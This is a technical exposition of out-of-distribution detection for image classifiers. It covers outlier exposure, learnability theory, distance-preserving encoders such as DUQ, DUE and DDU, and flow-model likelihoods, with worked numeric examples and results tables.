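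They also found that outlier exposure can reduce a classifier's accuracy. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with other small photographs as outliers and α = 0.5, detection improved on most OOD sets, though not on handwritten digits. But the network became less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions, such as noise or pictures from another collection, fell by more than 10%. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images may also lower its confidence on unusual pictures of familiar classes.

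The loss of ordinary accuracy doesn't seem inevitable. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that outlier exposure changed accuracy from 95.2% to 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and left it at 77.2% on CIFAR-100. They used different outliers and a different network, and they didn't measure accuracy under changed conditions, so their results don't settle whether the larger loss is avoidable.

### Larger models and missing labels

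Larger networks trained on more varied images retain more of what a detector needs. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit's FPR95 was 80.4% with a ResNet-50 and 44.8% with the largest DINOv2 transformer, ViT-G/14. But Li and colleagues found that the linear oracle's AUROC for ViT-G/14 was still more than 0.05 below 1, and that the best of six practical scores was below the oracle at every model size. A nonlinear oracle might get closer to 1, but that would widen the gap between the oracle and the practical scores.

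Part of the benefit of scale can come from training on the test images. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and noticed that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes. More recently, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reported an FPR95 of only 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD for a network called EVA02-L. The same caution applies to this result because the network's training included ImageNet-21K. The figure is also for the best of 21 detectors on ImageNet-OOD.

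The benchmark's own 655 OOD images are a harder test because they are mislabelled pictures from ImageNet itself, which gives detectors less chance to exploit a difference in source. One is a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. Scale helped, but most of the OOD images still passed as in-distribution. The lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, from DINOv3-7B, compared with 80.2% for the best detector on a ResNet-50, which has less than 1/200 as many parameters.

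The same study then tried vision-language models, which compare an image with written labels. Its score adds labels for things outside ImageNet and computes

d = Σ_ID exp(s/0.01) / [Σ_ID exp(s/0.01) + Σ_extra exp(s/0.01)],

where s is the similarity between the image and a label. The first sum covers the 1,000 ImageNet classes and the second covers the extra labels. Suppose the barb has a similarity of 0.30 to "electric ray" and 0.32 to "Denison barb", and every other label is too dissimilar to matter. Without "Denison barb" on the list, the score is 1. With it, the score drops to 0.12.

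The study kept the models fixed and changed only the extra labels. The figures below are averages over eight models.

| Extra labels | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None (best logit score for each model) | 77.8% |
| General dictionary terms unlike the ImageNet classes | 74.6% |
| Close relatives of each ImageNet class, suggested by a language model | 58.6% |
| The true labels of the OOD images | 13.8% |

With the 522 true labels added, the best vision-language model accepted 6.0% of the OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images (its FPR95). Its image features must therefore have kept most of the difference between the ID and OOD images, with a total variation distance of about 0.89 or more, apart from sampling error. With about 19,600 suggested labels instead, the same model accepted 51.3% of the OOD images, so the main obstacle for these models was knowing which labels to add. They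 learned from captions covering far more than ImageNet's classes, so this doesn't establish that an ordinary classifier's features keep as much of the difference.

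## Can OOD detection be learned from in-distribution data alone?

The vision-language models improved most when given labels for the OOD images. Learning theorists have studied what a detector can achieve with only ID examples and a general assumption about what the OOD inputs might be.

### PAC learning without OOD examples

In ordinary PAC learning, an algorithm receives labelled examples and picks a rule from a fixed collection, such as all the classifiers a network can compute with different weights. The collection is learnable if some algorithm can, with probability at least 1 − δ, pick a rule whose error is within ε of the lowest in the collection. The number of examples required may depend on ε and δ, but not on the distribution of the data.

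A collection of yes-or-no rules is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules that accept all numbers above some cutoff have a VC dimension of 1, because they can accept or reject any single number but can't accept one number and reject a larger one. Ordinary neural networks of a fixed size have a finite VC dimension.

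*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, by Fang, Li and colleagues, extends a 2022 conference paper that adapted this definition to OOD detection. The training examples come only from the ID distribution, but the error includes both kinds of mistake. If a share α of test inputs is OOD, then, leaving aside wrong class labels,

error = (1 − α) × false-alarm rate + α × miss rate.

A learning problem consists of a collection of rules and a family of pairs, each made up of an ID and an OOD distribution. The algorithm knows the family but not which pair it faces. Detection is learnable if, with enough ID examples, one algorithm gets as close as we like to the lowest possible error for every pair in the family. Most of the impossibility proofs use the fact that two pairs with the same ID distribution produce the same training data, so the algorithm needs a rule that works for both.

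### Overlap between ID and OOD inputs

Fang and colleagues derive a condition that any learnable problem must satisfy when α is unknown. For every α, the lowest error must equal (1 − α) times the lowest false-alarm rate plus α times the lowest miss rate, where the two rates may come from different rules. If the collection contains both a rule that accepts everything, and so has no false alarms, and a rule that flags everything, and so has no misses, the condition requires the lowest error to be zero.

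OOD detection cannot be learned from in-distribution (ID) data alone when ID and OOD inputs overlap. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and OOD inputs between 1 and 3. If 10% of test inputs are OOD, the best detector accepts everything between 1 and 2. If 90% are OOD, the best detector flags everything in that range. The error is 5% in both cases, but making the wrong choice in either raises it to 45%. The ID examples come from the same distribution in both cases, so a learner cannot tell from them which choice is right, however many it has.

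Garov and Chaudhuri point out that some overlapping families become learnable if the algorithm knows α. But knowing α doesn't reveal where the OOD inputs lie. Overlap can still prevent learning when performance is measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on α. Suppose half of the ID slides are type A and half are type B. If all the OOD inputs look like type A, the best score ranks B above A and has an AUROC of 0.75. If they all look like type B, the same score has an AUROC of 0.25.

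Fang and colleagues give an exact condition for when OOD detection can be learned, assuming that inputs are bounded and the family contains only finitely many ID distributions. For each ID distribution, a single rule must be nearly the best available on the ID inputs and on every OOD distribution paired with them. The paper suggests that ID and OOD data overlap in some near OOD tasks, and it describes the feasibility of near OOD detection as an open question.

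### Separate supports and finite input spaces

Suppose instead that the ID and OOD supports are separate, so no input can come from both. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable over all such pairs if the rules have a finite VC dimension, some rule accepts infinitely many inputs, and every input is flagged as OOD by at least one rule. These pairs include every way of dividing a finite set of inputs into ID and OOD, but rules with a finite VC dimension can't reproduce every division of a large set. So for some pairs, even the best rule makes mistakes, and which mistakes are preferable depends on α.

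The paper's main positive result for neural networks concerns fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. For some network size, detection with separate supports is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If it is finite, larger networks of the right shape also work. The paper calls the set of possible inputs the "feature space", meaning the inputs to the whole network, such as images, rather than the feature vectors z that an encoder produces.

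The theorem also covers detectors that apply the maximum softmax probability or the energy score to such a network's outputs. Fang and colleagues present this as theoretical support for those scores. The support is limited, because the theorem shows only that some algorithm could choose suitable weights, not that ordinary classifier training would find them.

Digital images are finite in number, so the theorem's condition holds for them, but this gives no useful sample size. Suppose a detector accepts only images in its training set. If M ID images are equally likely, the share missing from a training set of n examples is about e^(−n/M), so a false-alarm rate of 5% requires about 3M examples. M is far too large for this to be practical, since tiny changes in brightness alone turn one slide into about 2^238,581 images, as noted earlier.

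A better algorithm can't avoid this problem without a stronger assumption. A proof by Garov and Chaudhuri implies that if M possible inputs can be divided into ID and OOD in any way, an algorithm with at most M/3 training examples has an average error of at least 25% on some pair of ID and OOD distributions when half of the test inputs are OOD. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, M/3 has more than 362,000 digits.

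In the proof, 2N of 3N inputs are ID and the other N are OOD, but the algorithm isn't told which. A training set of N ID examples covers at most N of the inputs. At least N ID inputs therefore remain unseen, and the algorithm can't use the training data to distinguish them from the N OOD inputs.

### Disjoint supports and unlimited data

The definition so far requires one sample size to be enough for every pair in the family, which Garov and Chaudhuri call uniform learnability. They also define non-uniform learnability, in which the algorithm keeps drawing ID examples until its stopping rule is met. The number required may depend on the ID distribution and may have no upper limit across the family. This test is more lenient because the algorithm can collect more data when the ID inputs turn out to be widely scattered.

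They focus on problems where some rule separates each pair perfectly. In that case, knowing α in advance makes no difference to whether detection is learnable. They also let the algorithm output any rule, so a neural network's limited capacity can't cause a failure.

Even so, detection isn't learnable for the family of all pairs with disjoint supports. The proof starts with ID inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the algorithm almost always stops within 1,000 examples. Choose any point y between 0 and 1, remove an interval of length 0.000001 around it from the ID support, and move that interval's probability to the point 3. Let every OOD input equal y. The two supports are disjoint, but there is about a 99.9% chance that none of the first 1,000 examples would have fallen in the removed interval, so the training data look the same as before.

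To avoid misses, the algorithm must therefore usually flag y, even when it is trained on the original, unbroken range. The same reasoning applies to every y between 0 and 1, so the algorithm must flag most of the range and cause many false alarms. In numbers, suppose its average error is at most λ on every pair. It can accept each y with a probability of at most about λ/α, so its false-alarm rate on the unbroken range averages at least 1 − λ/α. Its error there is at least (1 − α)(1 − λ/α), and since this can't exceed λ,

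λ ≥ α(1 − α).

If half of the test inputs are OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an average error below 25%. If 10% are OOD, the limit is 9%, only one percentage point below the error from accepting every input.

The example also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the collection of rules is learnable in the ordinary sense and contains a nearly perfect rule for each pair. A collection that contains, for each x, the rule "accept everything between 0 and 1 except x" has a VC dimension of 1 and would be easy to learn from labelled examples of both kinds, because one OOD example would reveal x. ID examples alone do not reveal which point is missing.

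### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri find several assumptions that rule out such hidden gaps. The last two columns give the answers for non-uniform and uniform learnability.

| Assumption about the pairs | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the ID distribution? | Learnable with one sample size for all pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the width of the ID support has a known limit |
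| Disjoint supports, and a smooth density for either the ID or the OOD distributions | Yes | Yes, under the same limit |
| Disjoint supports and a convex ID support | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even with a limit on width |

Most of their algorithms approximate one cautious procedure, which accepts an input only if it lies outside the OOD support of every pair in the family that could have produced the training examples. This procedure never misses an OOD input, so detection is learnable this way if the procedure's false alarms disappear as the training set grows.

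A density is smooth here if it is Hölder continuous, meaning that its values at any two points differ by at most C times the γ-th power of the distance between them, for some known C and γ. On a line with C = γ = 1, an OOD density that is zero at an ID example can be no higher than 0.1 at a distance of 0.1, so the interval within 0.1 of the example contains at most 1% of OOD inputs. Halving the radius cuts that share to a quarter but only doubles the number of intervals needed to cover the ID range, so smaller intervals give a lower miss rate. This is one of the few positive results that allow OOD inputs arbitrarily close to ID inputs. However, it requires knowing C and γ, and the smoothness of an OOD density can't be learned from ID data.

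A convex support contains the line segment between any two of its points, so the algorithm can safely accept the convex hull of its examples, which is the smallest convex region that contains them. In one dimension this works well, because the hull is the interval from the lowest example to the highest. But if 99% of ID inputs lie exactly on a circle and the rest lie inside it, the hull is a polygon that touches the circle only at the examples, so the detector flags about 99% of new ID inputs as OOD. Requiring the ID distribution to have a density rules this case out, because a circle has no area. However, ID inputs can still cluster near any subset of a polygon's corners, and any fixed sample size is too small if the polygon has enough corners.

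### A learner for separated supports

When the ID and OOD supports are more than τ apart, the algorithm accepts every input within τ of a training example. Suppose τ = 1 and ID inputs lie between 0 and 2 or between 5 and 6. OOD inputs can then lie only below −1, between 3 and 4, or above 7. With training examples at 0.4 and 5.5, the detector accepts everything from −0.6 to 1.4 and from 4.5 to 6.5, so it wrongly flags an ID input at 1.8 as OOD. A third example at 1.3 corrects this error by extending the first interval to 2.3. Adding ID examples never makes the detector accept an OOD input, because every ID example is more than τ from anywhere an OOD input can lie.

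To find a sample size, suppose the algorithm knows that the ID support is at most 10 wide. All ID inputs are then within 10 of the first example, a range that 20 cells of length 1 can cover. The detector accepts a whole cell if it contains at least one example. We can ignore any cell that contains less than 0.25% of ID inputs, since 20 such cells contain less than 5% in total. The chance that n examples all miss a particular one of the other cells is at most e^(−0.0025n), so with 2,397 examples, the probability that every one of these cells contains an example is at least 95%. The detector then has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and no misses.

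In general, if M cells cover the range, the argument requires (M/ε) × ln(M/δ) examples. The number of cells grows very quickly with dimension. For an ID support at most 10τ wide, Garov and Chaudhuri use up to 800 cells in two dimensions, which requires about 155,000 examples. In ten dimensions they use about 10^18 cells.

A better algorithm could reduce these numbers, but not to a practical level in the worst case. A ball 10τ wide in m dimensions has room for at least 5^m points more than τ apart. Any division of these points into ID and OOD satisfies the separation assumption, so the earlier argument about dividing inputs applies. With fewer than 5^m/3 examples, every algorithm has an average error of at least 25% on some ID-OOD pair when half of the inputs are OOD. This threshold is about 3 million examples for ten dimensions and 5 × 10^17 for 26, the lower estimate of ImageNet's intrinsic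 dimension.

These worst cases scatter the ID inputs over a huge number of isolated places. Tissue slides may be far more orderly, in which case the same algorithm would need far fewer examples. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that an average-case analysis would give more positive results, since nobody chooses benchmark datasets to defeat a particular detector.

### How an encoder can undo the separation

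Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that ID and OOD data may be well separated in the feature space of a suitably trained network. But the encoder z = x₁ showed that separation between images doesn't guarantee this. Let m be the largest number for which every ID input x and OOD input x′ satisfy

distance between f(x) and f(x′) ≥ m × distance between x and x′.

Suppose the features of an ID image and an OOD image are always at least m times as far apart as the images themselves. If m is positive, images more than τ apart have features more than mτ apart. A detector that accepts only images whose features are within mτ of a training feature will then reject every OOD image that is more than τ from all training images. If an ID image and an OOD image have the same features, m must be zero and this guarantee no longer holds.

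The detector also needs a value for m, which ID data don't provide. Suppose the ID inputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the OOD inputs are (1, 5) and (−1, 5), and the encoder is z = x₁ + 0.01x₂. Each OOD input is at least 5 away from every ID input, but the OOD features, 1.05 and −0.95, are each 0.05 away from the nearest ID feature, 1 or −1. A detector that accepts features within 1 of a training feature misses both OOD inputs, even though the ID and OOD features don't overlap.

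The overlap problem returns when slides and stray files share the same features. Suppose 10% of slides and 30% of stray files have the same feature vector v, although no slide is identical to a stray file. A detector working from the pixels could in principle make no errors. A detector working from z must either accept or flag every file that maps to v, so its error is at least the smaller of (1 − α) × 0.1 and α × 0.3. If 20% of files are stray, accepting v is better and adds 6 percentage points of error. If 50% are stray, flagging v is better and adds 5. The hospital cannot determine from its ID slides what share of files are stray or how many of those map to v.

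A theorem about separate supports can therefore apply to the images but not to the features the detector uses. The reverse can also happen. If ID inputs lie between 0 and 1 and OOD inputs lie just above 1, an encoder that outputs 0 for inputs up to 1 and 5 for larger inputs puts the two groups far apart.

### Learning from positive examples

Another approach is to restrict the shape of the boundary between ID and OOD inputs, rather than where OOD inputs lie. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, note that OOD detection with a single ID class amounts to learning from positive examples only. They assume the true rule separating ID from OOD inputs belongs to a known collection. The natural algorithm classifies an input as ID only if every rule in the collection that is consistent with the examples does so.

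If the true rule is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, this algorithm accepts the smallest such rectangle containing the examples. It never misses an OOD input, and its false-alarm rate falls as the number of examples grows. If the true rule accepts one side of a straight line, the algorithm accepts the convex hull of the examples, which can exclude nearly all ID inputs, as in the circle example. The general condition for success is that the collection still has finite VC dimension after adding all finite intersections of its regions. Rectangles meet this condition because their intersections are rectangles, while half-planes fail it because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides.

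That condition lets the algorithm output a region outside the original collection. Training a network of fixed size can't do this, because it only chooses the weights. Ben-David and colleagues give the exact condition for algorithms that must stay within the collection, and it can hold even when the collection lacks the safe answer. Suppose the possible ID sets are {1}, {2} and {1, 2, i} for any whole number i of at least 3. If the training data contains many 1s and 2s and nothing else, the safe answer is {1, 2}, which isn't in the collection. The algorithm can instead pick i at random from 1,000 candidates and output {1, 2, i}, so the chance of wrongly accepting any particular OOD number is at most 0.1%.

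No such trick works for some other collections. Ben-David and colleagues construct one with a VC dimension of 1 that isn't learnable within the collection, even if the sample size may depend on the true rule. This agrees with Garov and Chaudhuri's results that a simple collection of rules can't make up for the lack of negative examples.

### Substitutes for OOD examples

Some positive results replace the missing OOD examples with knowledge of where test inputs can occur. Fang and colleagues consider pairs of ID and OOD distributions whose equal mixture has a density between 1/b and b, relative to a fixed measure of volume. Detection is learnable if the total volume is finite and the collection of detection rules has limited complexity and contains a perfect rule for each pair.

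The case of a single ID class shows why this helps. OOD inputs must be present wherever ID inputs are absent, so an algorithm can choose the rule that accepts all the training examples and the smallest total volume. The true rule also accepts all the examples, so the chosen rule's volume is no larger than the true rule's. This means the volume it wrongly accepts can't exceed the volume it wrongly flags. The limits on density then imply that the miss rate is at most b² times the false-alarm rate. With b = 2 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the miss rate is at most 4%. But for photographs and ordinary volume in pixel space, b would be enormous, because natural images occupy so little of that space.

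Unlabelled files can provide a more useful measure. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, give the algorithm ID examples and unlabelled samples from a reference distribution. In the simplest version of their assumption, no region's share of test inputs exceeds 1/σ times its share of the reference distribution, for a known σ. Every collection with a finite VC dimension V then becomes learnable. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the required number of samples is

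(V + log(1/δ)) / (εσ)².

A hospital could use last year's unsorted files as the reference. If chest X-rays make up 1% of this year's files and 0.5% of last year's, they are compatible with σ = 0.5. If last year's source never produced X-rays, no value of σ works. Unlike the method of Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, this theorem doesn't require the share of stray files or an upper bound on it. However, it requires the collection to contain a perfect rule, which is impossible if ID and OOD inputs collide in feature space. Like the result Du and colleagues prove for SAL, it also gives no guarantee for a kind of stray file that the unlabelled data couldn't have contained.

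Detectors that keep learning from unlabelled inputs can also become less accurate. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested a method that adds the most unfamiliar inputs to a store of supposed OOD examples, which it then uses to score new inputs. When OOD inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the store consisted of ID inputs, and AUROC was 0.163 lower on average than for the same detector without updates. Accepting only inputs that passed a conformal test against a fixed set of ID examples kept the store mostly free of ID inputs but didn't improve detection.

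The same paper proves a limit on detection that holds even with unlimited unlabelled data. Suppose 10% of slides look unusual, 5% of incoming files are stray, and the stray files look exactly like the unusual slides. Unusual-looking files then make up 14.5% of the stream. The stream would be identical if there were no stray files and a new scanner had raised the share of unusual slides to 14.5%. A detector that must keep its false alarm rate at or below 10% in the second case can flag at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the unusual files. Because the two streams are identical, it also catches at most 69% of the stray files in the first case. If half of the files were stray, the limit would be 18%. No such limit applies to stray files that look different from every slide the scanner might produce.

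## Would keeping more of the input solve the problem?

Differences between ID and OOD images don't help a detector if the encoder maps the images to nearly the same features. Researchers have tried to avoid this by building encoders that preserve distances between images, or by modelling whole images instead of a classifier's features.

### Encoders that preserve distances

An encoder f is bi-Lipschitz if there are two positive constants, a and b, such that

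a × ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b × ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of images x and x′, where ‖ ‖ stands for straight-line distance. With a = 0.5 and b = 2, images 10 apart have features between 5 and 20 apart. The lower bound rules out collisions, because two different images always have features some distance apart. The upper bound stops slight noise from moving the features far, which helps the classifier to generalise.

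A known value of a would also supply the constant that the detector for separated supports needs when it works from features.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried to encourage this behaviour in DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification). DUQ learns a centre for each class in feature space. The closeness of an image to the centre of class c, K_c, is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance, and the score is the highest K_c. The training loss includes a gradient penalty,

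λ × (‖∇ Σ K_c‖² − 1)²,

where the gradient ∇ records how fast the sum of the K_c changes with each pixel, and λ is the penalty's weight. The penalty is zero when the gradient has length 1, so it discourages both too much and too little sensitivity. A one-sided version that penalises only lengths above 1 would allow a network with a constant output, and it didn't help on a two-dimensional test problem.

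An encoder whose gradient has length 1 can still give different inputs the same feature. For example, the encoder z = x₁ has the gradient (1, 0) everywhere, but it gives the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 5) the same feature. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their account of why the penalty helps speculative, and they acknowledge that the penalty has no effect in directions at right angles to the gradient. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,527 independent directions of this kind.

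### Why some residual blocks are invertible

Another approach uses residual blocks, the components of a ResNet, which compute F(x) = x + g(x). Let L be the Lipschitz constant of g, the smallest number for which g never multiplies the distance between two inputs by more than L. If L is below 1, g can't cancel the difference between two inputs:

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − L) × ‖x − x′‖.

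Different inputs therefore always give different outputs. *Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018) also shows how to recover the input from an output y. The method starts with x = y and repeatedly replaces x with y − g(x). Each step multiplies the remaining error by at most L. For example, if g(x) = −0.5x and y = 1, the steps give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the correct answer of 2. If g(x) = −x instead, L is 1 and F(x) is 0 for every input, so the input cannot be recovered.

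Spectral normalisation can limit L. In these blocks, g consists of weight matrices with functions such as ReLU between them. ReLU never increases distances, so L is at most the product of the matrices' spectral norms. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. During training, the method estimates each norm and scales the matrix down if the estimate exceeds a chosen limit. With limits below 1, Behrmann and colleagues built invertible classifiers about as accurate as ordinary ones on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

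The guarantee weakens with depth because the lower bounds of successive blocks multiply. For ten blocks with L = 0.9, the bound still allows the network to shrink distances by a factor of up to 10 billion. Invertibility also applies only to the mapping from the input to z, so the logits can still discard information that z contains.

### The limit set by dimension

The formula x + g(x) requires an output of the same length as the input, but most image encoders produce a much shorter one. For these encoders, the lower bound can't hold everywhere.

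Suppose a continuous encoder turns two pixel values into one feature. For each point on a circle in the plane of possible images, subtract the opposite point's feature from that point's feature. If the difference is 3 at one point, it is −3 at the opposite point, so it must be 0 somewhere in between, where two opposite points have the same feature.

The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends this argument to more dimensions. Any continuous map from the surface of a ball in m + 1 dimensions to m numbers gives the same m numbers to some pair of opposite points. If n is greater than m, every open region of n-dimensional space contains such a surface, so no continuous encoder from n values to m features can keep all the inputs in the region distinct. An encoder that satisfies the upper bound of the bi-Lipschitz condition is continuous, so it can't also satisfy the lower bound. If the region contains a ball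 of radius r, the encoder gives the same features to some pair of images almost 2r apart.

Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that earlier work used networks that shorten their inputs but overlooked this limit. That earlier work also often allowed Lipschitz constants above 1 because they gave better results. This removes the guarantee even for blocks that keep the full length, since g(x) = −x is then possible.

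Like the counting argument, this limit doesn't prove that any collision is harmful. The lower bound could still hold among all the images of interest if they lie on a low-dimensional shape, like the 43-dimensional one considered earlier. But someone would have to prove it for that shape, and neither the gradient penalty nor spectral normalisation provides a proof.

Smith and colleagues offer another explanation of why these networks still do well. Convolutional networks shrink their inputs in steps equivalent to keeping, for example, every second pixel. A row of pixels (0, 100, 0, 100) then becomes (0, 0), just as a black row would, whereas (0, 0, 100, 100) becomes (0, 100). Fine patterns can therefore disappear while broad ones survive. They prove that, under certain conditions, a residual block with L below 1 preserves at least a fixed share of the distance between the broad patterns of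 two images.

One condition is that the two images differ mainly in broad patterns. For the result to cover a whole network, their features must also differ mainly in broad patterns before every shortening step. Smith and colleagues don't think this can be proved without further assumptions. Even if it holds, the result doesn't cover images that differ from the training data mainly in fine texture.

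### What the constraints achieved

On CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD images, the gradient penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 and lowered its accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 0.906, so much of the gain only brought DUQ up to that level. An ensemble of five ordinary classifiers reached 0.933. With pictures of clothing as ID data and handwritten digits as OOD inputs, the best penalty raised AUROC only from 0.948 to 0.955, and a penalty ten times as strong lowered it to 0.932.

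DUE, a later method, replaces the class centres with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.958 for DUE on house numbers, compared with 0.876 for the earlier method it builds on. But DUE used a Wide ResNet with spectral normalisation, while the earlier method used VGG-19, a network without residual connections, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the architecture.

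Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues simplified the approach in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021). Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fits a Gaussian to each class's features and uses the resulting density as the score. They compared it with DUQ and with SNGP, which combines spectral normalisation with an approximate Gaussian process. The figures below are AUROCs for Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Tiny ImageNet is a set of downsized ImageNet pictures.

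| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, entropy of its probabilities | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Five classifiers combined | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU did as well as an ensemble of five networks with a fraction of the computation, while DUQ did worse than the ordinary classifier on all three OOD datasets. The results don't show how much spectral normalisation contributed. SNGP uses it too, so DDU's lead over SNGP on house numbers probably comes mostly from its scoring method. Mukhoti and colleagues cite Smith and colleagues to support the claim that spectral normalisation makes encoders bi-Lipschitz, but Smith and colleagues prove that it can't in networks that reduce the dimension of their inputs.

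Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, tested DUE and a density-based method with no constraint, with residual connections alone, and with the full bi-Lipschitz constraint. They attribute most of the protection against feature collapse to the residual connections. A likely reason is that an ordinary layer can drop a difference between inputs by giving it a weight of zero, whereas a residual block, which outputs x + g(x), has to learn a g that cancels the difference.

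The full constraint improved detection on simple tasks, such as those using handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data. It brought no significant gain on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of tissue slides. It also made classifiers less accurate when conditions changed. For example, a network forced to record colour did worse on coloured digits after training on ordinary ones.

Charpentier and colleagues also tried to keep information by training the network to reconstruct the image from its features. In small test problems, some features that didn't help separate the classes still collapsed completely, and detection didn't improve. Lengthening the feature vector often made the classifier more accurate, but very long vectors could make training unstable and detection worse.

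Broader training data helped more. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, pretraining DUE's network on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 raised its average detection score from 81.7 to 90.2 out of 100. This fits the earlier finding that a classifier detects other domains better when it also learns to predict the features of a broadly trained teacher. In both cases, the network learned which differences between images are worth keeping, which it can't learn from a limit on distances.

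### The wrong distance

If preserving distances prevented missed detections, a stronger constraint should improve detection. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, found no strong correlation between constraint strength and detection performance for these methods. Most of their tests, however, measured how well a model's uncertainty separates its correct predictions from its errors as conditions change. Stronger constraints didn't reliably help there either. On rotated digits, stronger penalties in DUQ correlated with worse results (−0.83).

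Postels and colleagues suspect that straight-line distance between pixel values means little for images. Adding 20 brightness steps to every value in a 224 by 224 colour image of a tissue slide puts it about 7,760 units from the original, although it still shows the same tissue. Changing a 30 by 30 pixel patch by 100 steps, enough to add a conspicuous foreign object, puts it only about 5,200 units away. An encoder that preserved these distances exactly would place the brighter image farther from the original than the contaminated one.

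The 2021 paper on DUE says that distances between images are less meaningful and gives this as a reason to use an encoder. But the bi-Lipschitz constraint ties feature distances to pixel distances. Setting the constants a and b far apart gives the encoder more freedom to rearrange distances but weakens the guarantee.

A more recent design controls the bi-Lipschitz constants of the whole network directly. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, build a function of the form f(x) = αx + h(x). With a single input value, the slope of h stays between 0 and β, so the slope of f stays between α and α + β. With more values, h is the gradient of a convex function, and α and α + β are the two bi-Lipschitz constants. Limits set layer by layer, as in spectral normalisation, are looser. In a test that allowed a slope of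 up to 50 and required the steepest possible rise, a network with spectral normalisation reached 32.5% of the limit and the new design reached 99.9%.

Replacing DUQ's gradient penalty with this network raised the AUROC for distinguishing images of clothing from handwritten digits from 0.862 to 0.896. However, α was 0 in this test, which makes the design's stated lower bound zero, so the improvement is not evidence that a lower bound helps. The DUQ baseline also scored well below the 0.955 that van Amersfoort and colleagues had reported for the same two datasets with a different network.

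### Models of the whole image

A flow model is an invertible network that turns an image into a vector z of the same length. Training adjusts the network so that the vectors of ID images follow a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The density of an image is then

p(x) = p_z(f(x)) × |det J(x)|,

where p_z is the simple distribution's density and the determinant of J, the matrix of the network's slopes at x, measures how much the network expands volume there. If z = 2x, for example, the network spreads the same probability over twice the length, so the density of x is twice the density of z.

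Glow, a flow model for images, is invertible, so it has no collisions in z. Yet Liang and colleagues cite several studies in which Glow's likelihoods failed to separate OOD images from training images. They suspect that a training set is too small for a space with so many dimensions and leaves large gaps where the model can assign high density to OOD images. Li and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that flows learn how neighbouring pixels vary together rather than what an image shows. In either case, z still contains the difference between ID and OOD images, but the likelihood does not reflect it.

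An image can also have high density even if the model is unlikely to produce it. Suppose a model treats the 3,072 values of a small colour image as independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest when every value is 0, which is a uniform grey image. But the model almost never produces anything like it, because nearly all its images lie at a distance of about √3,072, or 55, from the grey image. Their log density is about 1,536 lower.

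Some researchers therefore test whether an image is typical instead of whether its density is high. A detector could flag the grey image because its distance from the origin is 0, while the typical distance is about 55. Li and colleagues object that the choice to test distance is arbitrary. An image whose values are all 1 lies at the typical distance, but its average value is about 55 standard deviations above the average expected under the model. A test of the average would catch this image, which the distance test would miss, but it would miss the grey image, whose average is the expected 0.

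### Density is not the probability of being OOD

Suppose a share π of inputs is OOD, and let p(x) and q(x) be the ID and OOD densities. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is OOD are

π/(1 − π) × q(x)/p(x).

A perfect flow model would give the density of ID inputs, p(x), but not the density of OOD inputs, q(x). Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which each input is a single number. ID inputs follow N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow N(2, 1). The last column assumes that half of the inputs are OOD.

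| x | ID density | OOD density | Probability that x is OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.0001 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 88% |

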